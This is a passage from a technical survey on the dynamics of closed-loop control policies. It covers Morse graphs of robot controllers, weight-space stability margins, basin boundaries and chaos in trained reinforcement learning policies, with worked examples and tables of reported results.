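In the running example, L is e, or about 2.72, so the distance is 0.68 for eight cells. This bound is so loose that the whole interval becomes one node. With 16 cells the distance halves, and the same three regions reappear. A loose bound can merge separate regions, but it never excludes a recurrent state as long as L really is a bound. In practice L is usually an estimate, as Vieira and colleagues acknowledge, so the guarantee depends on how good the estimate is.

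The result also depends on τ. At τ = 0.1, a state between −1 and +1 moves by at most about 0.04 per step. This is less than the distance L·d/2, which is about 0.14 for 16 cells, so the graph merges both attractors with the repeller. A longer τ separates them but requires more simulation.

A node shows only where recurrent states could be. It may contain one attractor, several resting states or a slow trajectory that cannot be distinguished from a cycle on the grid. Testing for hyperbolicity still requires running Newton's method inside each node and computing the eigenvalues.

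### Morse graphs of robot controllers

Vieira, Granados and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum (two state variables), a car that cannot reverse (three), and an acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint (four). The grids had 65,536 cells for the pendulum and about a million for the others. To measure the true basins, they simulated each controller from a dense set of starting states, 3.1 million of them for the pendulum.

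For a pendulum controller trained by reinforcement learning, the Morse graph method identified 98.5% of the goal's true basin, while a method that trains a neural network to estimate the basin identified 30%. In another test, the experimenters raised the torque limit of a conventional pendulum controller from 0.637 to 0.736. As the limit rose, an attractor and a saddle collided and disappeared. The Morse graph method recovered about 97% of the goal's basin at each setting, which is evidence that it can follow a closed loop through a bifurcation.

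Coarse grids caused most of the problems. The acrobot's graph contained an extra node, which Vieira and colleagues attribute to long trajectories that looked recurrent on the grid. For the learned car controller, the attractor first looked like a torus, because the car drives a loop when it arrives at the goal facing the wrong way. A finer grid gave a smaller attractor. For a conventional car controller, even a grid of a million cells produced a single "attractor" covering 74% of the states, although the goal's true basin covers only 8.6%. The method identified none of that basin, but it also did not wrongly assign any state to the goal.

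Much of the computation goes into simulating from every corner of the grid. In *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) replace most of these simulations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts where each state goes and how uncertain the prediction is. They enlarge each cell's image to allow for the uncertainty, then build the graph as before.

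| System and controller | State variables | Grid: basin found | Grid: simulation steps | Gaussian process: basin found | Gaussian process: simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, conventional | 2 | 97% | 6.6 million | 91% | 120,000 |
| Car, learned | 3 | 100% | 520 million | 100% | 10,000 |
| Lunar lander, time-optimal | 3 | 100% | 1 million | 79% | 300,000 |
| Acrobot, conventional | 4 | 96% | 1.1 billion | 100% | 100,000 |
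| Acrobot, partly learned | 4 | 99% | 2.1 billion | 100% | 2.5 million |

The savings come with a weaker guarantee, because the stated confidence applies separately at the centre of each cell, not to the graph as a whole. For the pendulum, the first graph used a confidence level of only 12.5% and wrongly placed 2% of all states in the goal's basin. After 900 more samples, the confidence level reached 95% and these errors disappeared. The lander was harder, with 1% to 22% of all states wrongly placed in the basin. Its goal is a line of landed states that differ in the lander's remaining mass, so it is not an attractor, and more data did not fix the model.

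### The cost of dimension

A grid with k cells along each axis has kⁿ cells in n dimensions. For the acrobot, which has four axes, 32 cells per axis makes about a million cells. For the sliding-mass controller, which has 102 state variables, even two cells per axis would make about 5 × 10³⁰.

*MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this computation by compressing the state first. It trains an autoencoder, a network that reduces each state to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and a second network that predicts how those numbers change over time. It then builds a Morse graph in the compressed space, which usually has two dimensions, and reduces the graph to three nodes: success, failure, and starting states that could lead to either.

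The MORALS paper applies its method to a simulated humanoid standing up, which has 67 state variables, and to recordings of a real three-fingered hand pushing a cube, which has 96. For the humanoid, 91% of the starting states that MORALS placed in the goal's basin of attraction succeeded (precision), and MORALS identified 91% of the starting states that succeeded (recall). For the hand, precision was 90% and recall was 97%.

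These numbers are less impressive than they look, because both controllers succeed from 80–90% of starting states. When MORALS compressed the humanoid's state to three dimensions instead of two, it placed the entire state space in the goal's basin and still scored 89% precision and 100% recall. With two dimensions, precision was two points higher, but MORALS missed 9% of the successes. On a harder task, where the hand had to lift the cube, precision fell to 65% with 100% recall. The controllers for the harder tasks succeed from 50–65% of starting states, so MORALS may have done little better there than predicting success every time.

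The results for the pendulum and for a cart balancing a pole are more convincing. Only 15% to 35% of starts succeed in these systems, yet precision was 94% for the pendulum and 86% for the cart, with recall of 85% and 77%. But both systems have few state variables, so the results don't show that compression works in high dimensions.

MORALS is also unreliable for counting attractors. Vieira and colleagues restarted every training run that found fewer than two, so they would have discarded even a correct finding of one. The Morse graph's guarantee covers only the learned dynamics in the compressed space. If the autoencoder maps two of the robot's attractors to the same place, no grid in that space can separate them. MORALS is therefore better for finding where to look for attractors than for certifying that a policy has no others.

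### Grid worlds, where nothing is missed

In a deterministic grid world, the functional graph described earlier is a Morse graph with no approximation error. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Shalley Dash used such graphs to find out why trained policies fail to reach some goals. Each policy takes the goal as an input, so each goal gives a separate closed loop. Dash trained 20 policies with different random seeds in each of five settings, including an 8×8 grid, a 12×12 grid and a grid with a bottleneck.

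In the main 8×8 setting, the policies reached the goal from 44% of start-goal pairs on average, but the figure ranged from 26% to 67% between seeds. A single policy's results could also differ greatly between neighbouring goals. One policy reached the goal at (3, 4) from every start, but when the goal was at (4, 3), most starts led to a cycle elsewhere on the grid.

Dash proposes a local test that takes little compute. It measures local goal support, the fraction of the goal's neighbouring cells from which the policy steps straight into the goal. If this is zero, no start can reach the goal, because every route must pass through a neighbouring cell. A goal counted as low-success if fewer than a quarter of starts reached it in time. In the main setting, the rule "support of at most 0.5" flagged such goals with a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.929. The F1 score was 0.925, and it stayed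 at or above 0.881 in all five settings.

Some of this accuracy is guaranteed, since a goal with zero support must fail. Low-success goals were also common, which makes high precision easier to reach. The rule is still useful because it needs only the policy's action in at most four cells.

Strong local support does not guarantee success. A policy can send every neighbouring cell into the goal and still send everything further away to another attractor. Among goals with full support, between 0.7% and 11.3% had low success, depending on the setting, and the largest rival basin covered between 4% and 28% of the grid on average. The eigenvalue test has the same limitation, since it can show that a goal attracts nearby states but not how far the basin extends.

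Across the 7,760 graphs from all five settings, the goal's basin covered at least three quarters of the grid in only 17%. In 54%, a single rival attractor had a larger basin than the goal and covered at least half of the grid. Most of the remaining graphs split the grid between several basins. A success rate alone would not distinguish these failures, which might require different kinds of training to fix.

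Because episodes have a time limit, the success rate depends on how long the policy takes to reach the goal, as well as on whether the start lies in the goal's basin. In the 8×8 grid, an episode lasts 16 steps and opposite corners are 14 steps apart. A policy that starts in the corner opposite the goal therefore fails if its route includes more than one two-step detour, even if that corner is in the goal's basin.

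### Cycles in recurrent policies

The recurrent policies that Li and colleagues studied in mazes are a useful case for the cycle test. Each maze was a 10×10 grid in which each cell had a 30% chance of being an obstacle, and the policy saw only the 3×3 block of cells around it. They trained some policies with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, and others with PPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks included simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model.

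Each policy played many episodes on the same task, and its hidden state settled into cycles whose period was set by the episode length. The cycles that passed Li and colleagues' checks closed to within about 10⁻⁵ in the full hidden state, so they are not artefacts of plotting it in two dimensions.

The first section's evidence that nearby trajectories converge is a finite-time Lyapunov indicator, the average of log(δ_{t+1}/δ_t), where δ is the gap between two rollouts. It is negative if the gap shrinks. For trained policies, it was mostly negative in all three cases that Li and colleagues plot: a GRU trained by evolution strategies on mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba model both trained by PPO on the game Jumper.

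In a maze with only four moves, a tiny change in the hidden state will rarely change the chosen move. Both rollouts then receive the same observations, so the indicator mainly measures whether small differences in the network's hidden state die out. It doesn't show what happens after a push large enough to change the route. After the larger pushes described earlier, the hidden state usually returned to its cycle, but in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games with moving opponents or prey, the return sometimes took much longer.

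They also computed eigenvalues at 50 states along one cycle of a GRU policy, and all had negative real parts. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation treats the network as a continuous-time system and leaves out its inputs. An eigenvalue of −2.5 in that system corresponds to −1.5 in the network's actual discrete steps, so deviations would grow. As the example with two matrices showed, eigenvalues at separate states also do not determine the multipliers of the whole cycle.

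A more direct test would place the section just after a reset. If every episode starts from the same environment state, only the hidden state can differ there, so the return map acts on the hidden state alone. Its eigenvalues are the multipliers needed for the hyperbolicity test.

### How far resets impose the cycle

Resets make periodic behaviour likely. Each episode starts from the same place, so a policy that has settled on one route sees the same observations every time. Suppose these observations repeat every T steps, and each step keeps hidden states within some region and multiplies the distance between any two of them by at most λ < 1. Li and colleagues prove that the region then contains exactly one periodic sequence of hidden states, and that every start in the region converges to it, because each full period multiplies the distance by at most λ^T. For λ = 0.9 and T = 20, that factor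 is about 0.12.

Li and colleagues argue that the cycles are still not a trivial result of the resets. They started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and replayed the observations from one successful route for 1,000 steps. Many of the hidden states settled into periodic sequences, but in most of these the network's actions did not match the route. In a real run, those actions would have led to different observations and broken the cycle. Only a few isolated clusters produced the right actions. Li and colleagues report finding such consistent cycles only in trained networks.

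This experiment shows that a cycle occurs only if the policy's actions reproduce its own observations, and that resets alone are not enough to produce a cycle. It also shows that the network has several periodic responses to the same observations, so the region in the proof cannot be the whole space of hidden states. The policy's initial hidden state can therefore affect which cycle it reaches. When the experimenters started a maze policy with a hidden state taken from an established cycle, it typically settled after about 50 steps instead of 250.

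The proof also applies to observations that never change (T = 1), and in that case the hidden state comes to rest. So as long as the network contracts in this way, the rhythm has to come from the observations rather than the network. In these experiments, the resets create the rhythm by repeatedly returning the policy to the same start, and training makes the network contract and the policy follow a consistent route.

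These cycles are real attractors of the closed loop when the policy runs with the same resets, because the resets are part of the environment. But if the start position varies at random between episodes, the observations no longer repeat exactly, and the proof gives no reason to expect a cycle. A task without resets could also produce a cycle if the behaviour repeats, as in a patrol, but Li and colleagues did not test such tasks.

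## Measuring how far the weights can move

Structural stability guarantees that all weights within some distance of the current policy produce the same pattern of motion, but it doesn't give that distance. The weight margin is the distance in weight space from the current policy to the nearest change of a chosen kind, so a policy can have a different margin for each kind of change. In the running example dx/dt = c + x − x³ at c = 0, the pattern of motion first changes at c = ±0.3849, so the margin for topological equivalence is 0.3849. If the attractor near +1 also has to stay within 0.1 of +1, the margin is 0.171, because the attractor reaches 0.9 at c = −0.171.

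Margins also depend on which weights the network uses to represent the policy. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights that leave it gives the same policy but changes how far the weights must move to produce a different one. A margin therefore means little unless it is compared with another change to the same weights, such as a training update or a rounding error.

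### A margin with an exact answer

In the sliding-mass task from the first section, suppose the policy observes both position and velocity and pushes back against them with strengths k1 and k2. Each step multiplies the pair (position, velocity) by the matrix

M = [[1, 1], [−k1, 1 − k2]].

Its eigenvalues are the roots of

p(λ) = λ² − (2 − k2)λ + (1 − k2 + k1).

The mass settles at the target from every start if both roots have absolute value below 1. For a quadratic like this one, that holds exactly when p(1) > 0, p(−1) > 0 and the product of the roots is below 1. Here p(1) = k1, p(−1) = 4 − 2k2 + k1, and the product is 1 − k2 + k1. The three conditions become

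k1 > 0, 2 + k1/2 > k2 and k2 > k1.

They describe a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4). Ger and Barak use the same plane to follow a network during training. Each side of the triangle corresponds to a different way for eigenvalues to reach the unit circle:

| Side | Eigenvalues on the unit circle | Motion on that side | Usual bifurcation in a nonlinear loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = 0 | One at +1 | The mass stops, but not necessarily at the target | Resting states merge or split |
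| k2 = k1 | A complex pair | The mass oscillates around the target forever | Neimark-Sacker: a closed curve of states appears around the target |
| k2 = 2 + k1/2 | One at −1 | The mass alternates between two opposite states | Period doubling: a cycle of two states appears |

At (0.25, 0.8) the eigenvalues are 0.6 ± 0.3i. The distances to the three sides, in the order of the table, are 0.25, 0.39 and 1.19. The stability margin is therefore 0.25, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is lowering k1 to 0.

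The margin for topological equivalence can be smaller. The determinant of M is 1 − k2 + k1, which is zero on the line k2 = 1 + k1. This line cuts through the triangle from (0, 1) to (2, 3). The determinant is positive below the line and negative above it, where M turns the plane over like a mirror. No continuous, invertible change of coordinates can convert a map that turns the plane over into one that doesn't, so the two sides belong to different topological classes. But every trajectory converges to the target on both sides and on the line itself, so crossing the line is harmless. The policy at (0.25, 1), the damped example from the first section, is 0.18 from this line and 0.25 from the edge of the triangle.

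### Estimating the margin from eigenvalues

With thousands of weights nobody can draw the triangle, but one can compute how quickly each eigenvalue moves. Let A be the matrix of first derivatives at a resting state, and let λ be an eigenvalue with right eigenvector v and left eigenvector u, so that Av = λv and uᵀA = λuᵀ. Differentiating the first equation with respect to a weight w gives

A′v + Av′ = λ′v + λv′.

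Multiplying from the left by uᵀ makes the two terms in v′ cancel, which leaves

dλ/dw = uᵀ(dA/dw)v / (uᵀv).

*First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* (Greenbaum, Li and Overton, 2019) covers this formula for general square matrices, provided λ is not a repeated eigenvalue.

A weight changes A directly, but it also moves the resting state at which we evaluate A. Both effects belong in the derivative:

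dA/dw = ∂A/∂w + (∂A/∂s)(ds/dw).

The factor ds/dw is the rate at which the resting state moves, which the implicit function theorem gave earlier. In the running example the slope is 1 − 3x², which doesn't contain c, so the direct term is zero and c changes the eigenvalue only by moving the resting state. The attractor at −1 moves at rate 1/2, and its eigenvalue rises from −2 at a rate of 3 per unit of c. Keeping only the direct term would lead to the false conclusion that no change in c can destabilise an attractor.

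Dividing the eigenvalue's distance from the border by its rate of change estimates the margin. Here the estimate is 2/3, or 0.667, but the attractor disappears at c = 0.3849. The estimate is too large because the eigenvalue changes faster as the attractor approaches the repeller. Near the point where they merge, the eigenvalue is proportional to the square root of the true margin, so the estimate is about twice that margin.

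The estimate can also point away from the nearest instability. For the sliding mass at (0.25, 0.8), both eigenvalues have size √(1 − k2 + k1), or about 0.67. The formula predicts that this size reaches 1 after a change of about 0.31, made by raising k1 and lowering k2. It also implies that lowering k1 makes the loop more stable, but this is true only until k1 = 0.16, where the two eigenvalues meet at 0.6. Below that value, they separate along the real line as 0.6 ± √(0.16 − k1), and one of them reaches 1 at k1 = 0, a change of only 0.25.

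Where the two eigenvalues meet, their rate of change is infinite. The damped policy at (0.25, 1) is at such a point. Both its eigenvalues equal 0.5, and lowering k1 by 0.0001 moves them to 0.49 and 0.51. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi, 2019) derives the general rule that, in a loop with a single adjustable gain, an eigenvalue repeated m times moves in proportion to the m-th root of the change in the gain.

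### Non-normal matrices and the stability radius

A similar problem arises when the eigenvalues are distinct but their eigenvectors are nearly parallel. Closed-loop matrices are usually non-normal, meaning they lack a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so uᵀv in the denominator can be very small compared with the lengths of u and v.

The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4. No change smaller than 0.5 can destabilise a diagonal matrix with those eigenvalues, but changing the lower-left entry of this matrix from 0 to 0.03 moves one eigenvalue to 1. The first-order formula gives a rate of 100 for that entry and so predicts instability at 0.005, which this time is much too small. Non-normality also makes deviations grow before they shrink. A deviation of 0.1 in the second coordinate becomes 1 in the first coordinate after one step. By then the state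 may be too far from the resting state for the matrix to describe its motion.

The stability radius avoids extrapolating from a derivative. For a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle, it is the size of the smallest change that puts an eigenvalue on the circle:

r(A) = min over θ of σ_min(e^{iθ}I − A).

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value, which measures how far a matrix is from having no inverse. For the non-normal matrix above, r is about 0.03. If A changes by at most K per unit of weight change, including the change caused by the resting state moving, then the resting state stays attracting for every weight change smaller than r/K.

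For the sliding mass at (0.25, 0.8), r(M) is about 0.185. This is smaller than the true margin of 0.25, because the formula allows changes to all four entries, whereas k1 and k2 affect only the bottom row. Restricting the changes to that row turns the formula into

min over |z| = 1 of |p(z)| / √(1 + |z − 1|²),

which is about 0.235. The remaining gap arises because the formula still allows changes with complex values. Both numbers are safe lower bounds, unlike the first-order estimate of 0.31.

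### The trapping-region bound

A simpler bound needs no eigenvalues. Suppose N is a trapping region of the closed-loop map F, and F maps every state in N to a point at least a distance d inside N's boundary. Suppose also that changing the weights by a distance δ moves the next state by at most Lδ, for every state in N. If δ is smaller than d/L, each next state moves by less than d and stays inside N, so N is still a trapping region.

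Each of these altered closed loops still has an attracting set in N, consisting of the states that remain after applying the map to N repeatedly. The argument is part of the theory Charles Conley set out in his 1978 monograph, *Isolated Invariant Sets and the Morse Index*. It does not require hyperbolicity or derivatives with respect to the state, so it also applies to ReLU policies. It does not determine what happens inside N, where the attractor may split or become chaotic.

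In continuous time, d is the smallest inward speed on the boundary and L is the largest change in velocity per unit change in weight. For the policy a = wx − x³ at w = 0, the attractor at 0 isn't hyperbolic, so its eigenvalue margin is zero. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the inward speed at both ends is 0.125 and L is 0.5, so the state cannot leave the interval for any w below 0.25, even though the attractor splits in two as soon as w becomes positive.

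The margin depends on the choice of region. In the running example at c = 0, L is 1 and the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 gives a margin of 0.375. Moving the interval's left end to 1/√3, or about 0.577, raises the margin to its exact value, 0.3849.

This best possible value is called the intensity of attraction. McGehee defined it for maps and, with Meyer, for differential equations, as the largest push that can act on the state indefinitely without making it escape from the attractor. According to *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021), if a second system's velocities differ from the original's by less than the intensity, the attractors of both systems lie in a bounded region that trajectories cannot leave. Dividing the intensity by L therefore gives a weight margin. *From Flows to Maps* (2026) points out that the intensity has different units for maps and differential equations, since a push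 in a map is a displacement per step. With time steps of 0.1, the running example withstands a push of 0.03849 per step, and dividing by the step length gives 0.3849 again.

With more state variables the bound is usually looser. For the sliding mass at (0.25, 0.8), a convenient region is the ellipse

x² + ((4x + 10v)/3)² ≤ 1,

where x is the position and v the velocity. Measured in the two squared quantities, the ellipse is a disc of radius 1, and each step shrinks it to radius 0.671. This gives d = 0.329. A unit change in the gains can move the next state by up to 3.61 in the same coordinates, so the margin is 0.091, about a third of the true value. Much of the loss comes from L, which assumes that the worst state coincides with the worst direction of weight change.

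For a deep network, a value of L that holds for every weight direction can be so large that the margin is useless. One can judge a particular update without L by comparing the old and new policies across N and checking that no next state has moved by d or more. As with the boundary check in the previous section, sampling states is enough only with a bound on how much the difference between the two policies' next states can vary between samples.

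### Morse graphs for a whole box of weights

A trapping region covers one attractor. A Morse graph covers all the recurrent regions and the routes between them, and can be built for many weight settings at once. In *A database schema for the analysis of global dynamics of multiparameter systems*, Arai, Kalies and colleagues (2009) divide the parameter space into boxes. For each box they draw an arrow from one cell of states to another if any parameter value in the box could carry a state from the first cell to the second. The resulting graph is valid for every setting in the box. They then group neighbouring boxes whose nodes match.

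In the running example, if c ranges from −0.37 to 0.37, the earlier eight-cell grid gives the same three nodes as for c = 0 alone. States between 0.5 and 1.5 cannot leave that interval, because the velocity at 0.5 is at least 0.375 − 0.37 = 0.005 for every c in this range. One computation therefore gives a margin of at least 0.37 for the two attractors and the region between them.

A node could contain no recurrent state. We can rule this out for the middle node because the velocity points outwards at both of its ends throughout the box, and so must be zero somewhere between them. The Conley index generalises this argument to more dimensions, using the directions in which trajectories cross the edge of a region to prove that it contains a recurrent state.

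If the box runs from −0.4 to 0.4, the velocity at 0.5 can be negative and all three nodes merge into one. A merged node may mean that the behaviour changes within the box, or only that the box or the cells are too large. Subdividing the box can narrow down where a change occurs. *Global Dynamics of Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) warns against instead building the graph for a single weight setting and assuming that it holds nearby.

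The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of weights, just as the number of cells does with the number of state variables. Dividing the range of each of twenty weights into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ boxes. Special structure can help. For example, *Global Dynamics for Steep Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Two Dimensions* (2015) covers all parameter values of a regulatory network model whose responses are nearly switches. Neural policies offer no comparable shortcut, so the practical choice is to study one or two directions in weight space, such as the straight segment between two checkpoints.

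### When the basin boundary moves

A weight change can preserve an attractor but move its basin boundary past a start state, so the margin for a behavioural goal depends on where the boundary moves. In the running example, the boundary moves left by about 1 per unit of c near c = 0, and it passes a start state at −0.1 when c = 0.099.

The boundary of a basin of attraction can jump even when the parameters change smoothly. In *Hausdorff Continuity of Region of Attraction Boundary Under Parameter Variation*, Fisher and Hiskens (2020) construct a family of smooth velocity fields on a line with a parameter p. At p = 0 there is an attractor at 0, and every state 1.5 or more away from it is stationary, so the basin runs from −1.5 to 1.5. For any positive p, the states between −3 and −1.5 drift right to the attractor, so the left edge of the basin jumps from −1.5 to −3. The attractor is hyperbolic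 throughout, but the states on the edge of its basin are not hyperbolic at p = 0.

Fisher and Hiskens prove that, on a compact state space without edges, the boundary moves continuously if the closed loop meets the Morse-Smale conditions along it. If the state space is unbounded, trajectories on the boundary must also stay bounded, and no new recurrent states may join it as the parameter varies.

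Fisher and Hiskens prove that the boundary consists of the stable manifolds of the resting states and cycles on it, and that this remains true after small changes. Chiang, Hirsch and Wu reported the decomposition for a fixed system in 1988, but their proof relied on a lemma that later turned out to be false. Fisher and Hiskens's proof is complete, under slightly stronger assumptions.

If the basin boundary moves continuously with the parameter, it cannot jump over a start state, so the nearest parameter value that changes the outcome puts the start state exactly on the boundary. The trajectory from there converges to an unstable resting state or cycle, which in the simplest case is a saddle. As the parameter approaches that value, the trajectory spends longer near the saddle. A search algorithm can therefore look for the margin by adjusting the parameter to increase this time, although the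 time may not increase steadily along the way.

Their example is a damped pendulum driven by a constant torque p, which starts at its resting state and loses its restoring force for 0.8 seconds. At p = 1.5 it recovers afterwards. The attractor and the saddle merge at p = 2, so the attractor has a margin of 0.5. But the pendulum stops recovering at p = 1.568, so the margin for recovery is only 0.068.

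### The shape of the safe set

A margin describes the largest safe ball around one policy. Safe weights outside the ball also matter, because training or averaging may need to move the weights from one safe policy to another. For linear policies that observe the whole state, Bu and colleagues prove that the gains stabilising a controllable single-input system form a connected set, and that this set can shrink continuously to a single point, so it has no holes.

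With two state variables the set is convex, like the triangle, so the average of two stabilising policies is also stabilising. This fails with three. In continuous time, two of their controllers give the characteristic polynomials

λ³ + 5λ² + 5λ + 24 and λ³ + λ² + λ + 0.9.

Both controllers are stable, but their average gives λ³ + 3λ² + 3λ + 12.45, which is unstable. The straight segment between them therefore passes through unstable policies, although a curved path through stable policies also joins them.

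If the policy observes only one combination of the state variables, the stabilising gains can form separate pieces. Bu and colleagues show that a system with n state variables and a single gain has at most n/2 pieces, rounded up. In their discrete-time example with four state variables, a gain of 0 puts all the eigenvalues at 0, and a gain of 1 puts two at 0.8 and two at 0.9. Both gains stabilise the loop, but a gain of 0.5 gives an eigenvalue of size 1.11. The loop is unstable for gains between about 0.342 and 0.997, and again above 1.0004. The policy with gain 1 therefore has a margin of only 0.0004, and its gain can't be changed continuously to the much safer value of 0 without making the loop unstable along the way.

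A policy may also have no stabilising gains. The position-only policy from the first section has none, because its line, k2 = 0, touches the triangle only at the corner (0, 0).

Restricting which measurements each part of a controller may use can split the safe set into many more pieces. *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi, 2019) constructs discrete-time systems with several inputs where the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The paper notes that the result of gradient-based training then depends heavily on the initial gain, and that training may converge to a poor local minimum.

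## Chaotic closed loops and their sensitivity to weights

In a chaotic closed loop, states stay in a bounded region but nearby trajectories separate exponentially. The average rate of separation is the Lyapunov exponent,

λ = (1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / initial gap),

for a vanishingly small initial gap and a long time t. The rate can depend on the direction of the gap, and we use the largest one. As with the finite-time version that Li and colleagues used, a negative value means that gaps shrink.

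A weight change acts like a small push at every step, so in a chaotic loop the old and new policies soon reach different states from the same start. This divergence alone does not show that the change crossed a bifurcation, because a bifurcation alters the whole pattern of trajectories, and small weight changes do that in only some chaotic loops.

### Runs that diverge in an unchanged pattern

Consider again the map on pairs of angles that sends (x, y) to (2x + y, x + y), and suppose that a policy with one weight w adds a constant to the first angle:

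(x, y) → (2x + y + w, x + y).

Two runs start from the same state, one with w = 0 and the other with w = 0.000001. The gap between their first angles is 1, 3, 8 and 21 millionths of a turn after steps 1 to 4, and it keeps growing by a factor of about 2.62 per step. After 14 steps it is about a third of a turn, and the two runs no longer resemble each other.

Yet the two closed loops are topologically equivalent. For every w, the shift φ(x, y) = (x, y − w) maps each trajectory of the loop with weight 0 onto a trajectory of the loop with weight w. A run of the new loop from (x, y − w) therefore stays within w of the old run from (x, y) forever. The policy's bifurcation set is empty, although its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2.62, or about 0.96 per step.

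This map is hyperbolic everywhere, so, as noted earlier, other small changes preserve its pattern too, although φ is then rarely so simple.

Comparing two chaotic policies from the same starting state is therefore informative for only about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, where δ is the size of the first difference between them. For longer runs, it makes more sense to compare the region the states occupy, the share of time they spend in each part of it, or the average reward. Trapping regions can also be used as before.

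### Chaos that keeps changing type

Many chaotic loops stretch states apart in some places and fold them back in others. Near a fold the growth rate can drop to zero, in which case the recurrent states don't form a hyperbolic set and the theorems no longer guarantee that the loop's behaviour survives small weight changes.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give an example with a single weight. The next state is (1 − s)a and the policy is a = ws, so the closed loop is the logistic map,

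next s = w·s(1 − s).

At w = 3.3 the state alternates between about 0.479 and 0.824. As w rises, the period of the attracting cycle doubles repeatedly, and chaos first appears at about 3.57. (Wang and colleagues put its onset at 3.3, which is too low.) Some higher values of w give stable cycles instead. Between about 3.828 and 3.841, for instance, almost every starting state leads to a cycle of three states.

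In the 1990s Graczyk and Świątek, and independently Lyubich, proved that every interval of w between 0 and 4, however short, contains a window of weights with an attracting cycle. But Jakobson had proved in 1981 that the chaotic weights have positive total length, so a weight chosen at random between 0 and 4 has a positive probability of being chaotic.

Every chaotic weight therefore has weights arbitrarily close to it whose loops have an attracting cycle. No change of coordinates can turn a loop with an attracting cycle into one without, so every chaotic weight is in the bifurcation set. A random weight has a positive probability of landing in this set, even though the set contains no interval. In the earlier one-weight examples, that probability was zero because the bifurcation set consisted of isolated points.

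The same thing happens in invertible loops. The standard example is the Hénon map, which sends (x, y) to (1 − ax² + y, bx). In 1991 Benedicks and Carleson proved that for small b, a set of values of a with positive total length gives a chaotic attractor. Mora and Viana extended this in 1993 to Hénon-like maps, which appear in typical families that pass through a homoclinic tangency. At such a tangency, a saddle's unstable manifold touches its own stable manifold without crossing it. Ures then showed that parameters with homoclinic tangencies lie arbitrarily close to the chaotic parameters Benedicks and Carleson found, so those chaotic parameters are also in the bifurcation set.

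### Newhouse's intervals

Sheldon Newhouse proved in the 1970s that the bifurcation set can contain whole intervals. The earlier picture of a parabola touching a band of horizontal lines explains part of this, but the stable manifolds of a chaotic set, and the unstable manifolds that fold over to touch them, each form a Cantor set of curves rather than a filled band. Each family crosses the line where contact is possible in a Cantor set of points, and there is a tangency wherever the two sets share a point. Changing a weight slides one set past the other, but they can still share a point at every weight value in an interval, even though both have gaps at every scale.

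Whether it breaks depends on what Newhouse called thickness, which compares each gap in a Cantor set with the pieces on either side. Removing the middle fifth of an interval, then the middle fifth of each remaining piece and so on, leaves pieces twice as long as the gap between them, so the thickness is 2. Removing middle halves instead gives a thickness of 1/2. If two Cantor sets span overlapping intervals, neither lies inside a gap of the other, and their thicknesses multiply to more than 1, they must share a point. Two copies of the middle-fifths set therefore share a point at every shift up to their full length, while almost every shift separates two copies of the middle-halves set.

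Newhouse showed that, for invertible maps of the plane that shrink areas near the saddle, sufficiently thick sets appear close to any homoclinic tangency. A typical family that passes through a tangency therefore has intervals of weights in which the weights that produce tangencies are dense. No closed loop in such an interval is structurally stable, so the whole interval lies in the bifurcation set. For some of these weights, the loop has the infinitely many attractors mentioned earlier. Most are cycles with long periods and tiny basins that a rollout would be unlikely to reach.

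Within such an interval, every weight change crosses a bifurcation, so knowing that a particular change has crossed one is almost uninformative. This fits Albers and Sprott's observation that small parameter changes in their networks often altered the topology of the dynamics but rarely the general type of motion.

Some bifurcations of chaotic loops do matter for behaviour. In the logistic example, the state stays between 0 and 1 as long as w is at most 4. Above 4, states near 0.5 map to values above 1 and then diverge to minus infinity. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke used the term "crisis" for this kind of event, in which a chaotic attractor grows until it touches the edge of its basin. At w = 4.001, escape takes about 100 steps on average, so most 10-step episodes would end before it happens. A chaotic weight near 3.9 has a margin of about 0.1 for staying between 0 and 1, even though its margin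 for topological equivalence is zero.

### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) estimated Lyapunov exponents on seven simulated control tasks to find out whether trained policies produce chaos. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, TD3 and DreamerV3. SAC and TD3 learn a policy directly from experience, while DreamerV3 also learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions.

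They then ran the policies without randomness for 1,000 steps from 20 start states. Alongside each run they tracked one perturbation of size 0.0001 for each state variable. Every 10 steps they rescaled the perturbations and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. The average logarithm of the growth gives the exponents.

| Task | SAC and TD3 | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with penalty |
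|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | negative | 0.0326 | −0.0275 |
| Cartpole Balance | negative | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Cartpole Swingup | negative | 0.0149 | 0.0235 |
| Walker Stand | positive | 0.1688 | 0.0654 |
| Walker Walk | positive | 0.1614 | 0.1405 |
| Walker Run | positive | 0.1345 | 0.1106 |
| Cheetah Run | positive | 0.0337 | 0.0283 |

A controller that took no actions had a Lyapunov exponent of about 0 on every task, so the instability comes from the policies acting on the environment. With an exponent of 0.16 per step, the gap between two trajectories doubles every 4.3 steps and grows from 0.0001 to about 1 after 57 steps. In one run of a SAC policy on Walker Walk, tilting the torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start visibly changed the rewards after about 50 steps.

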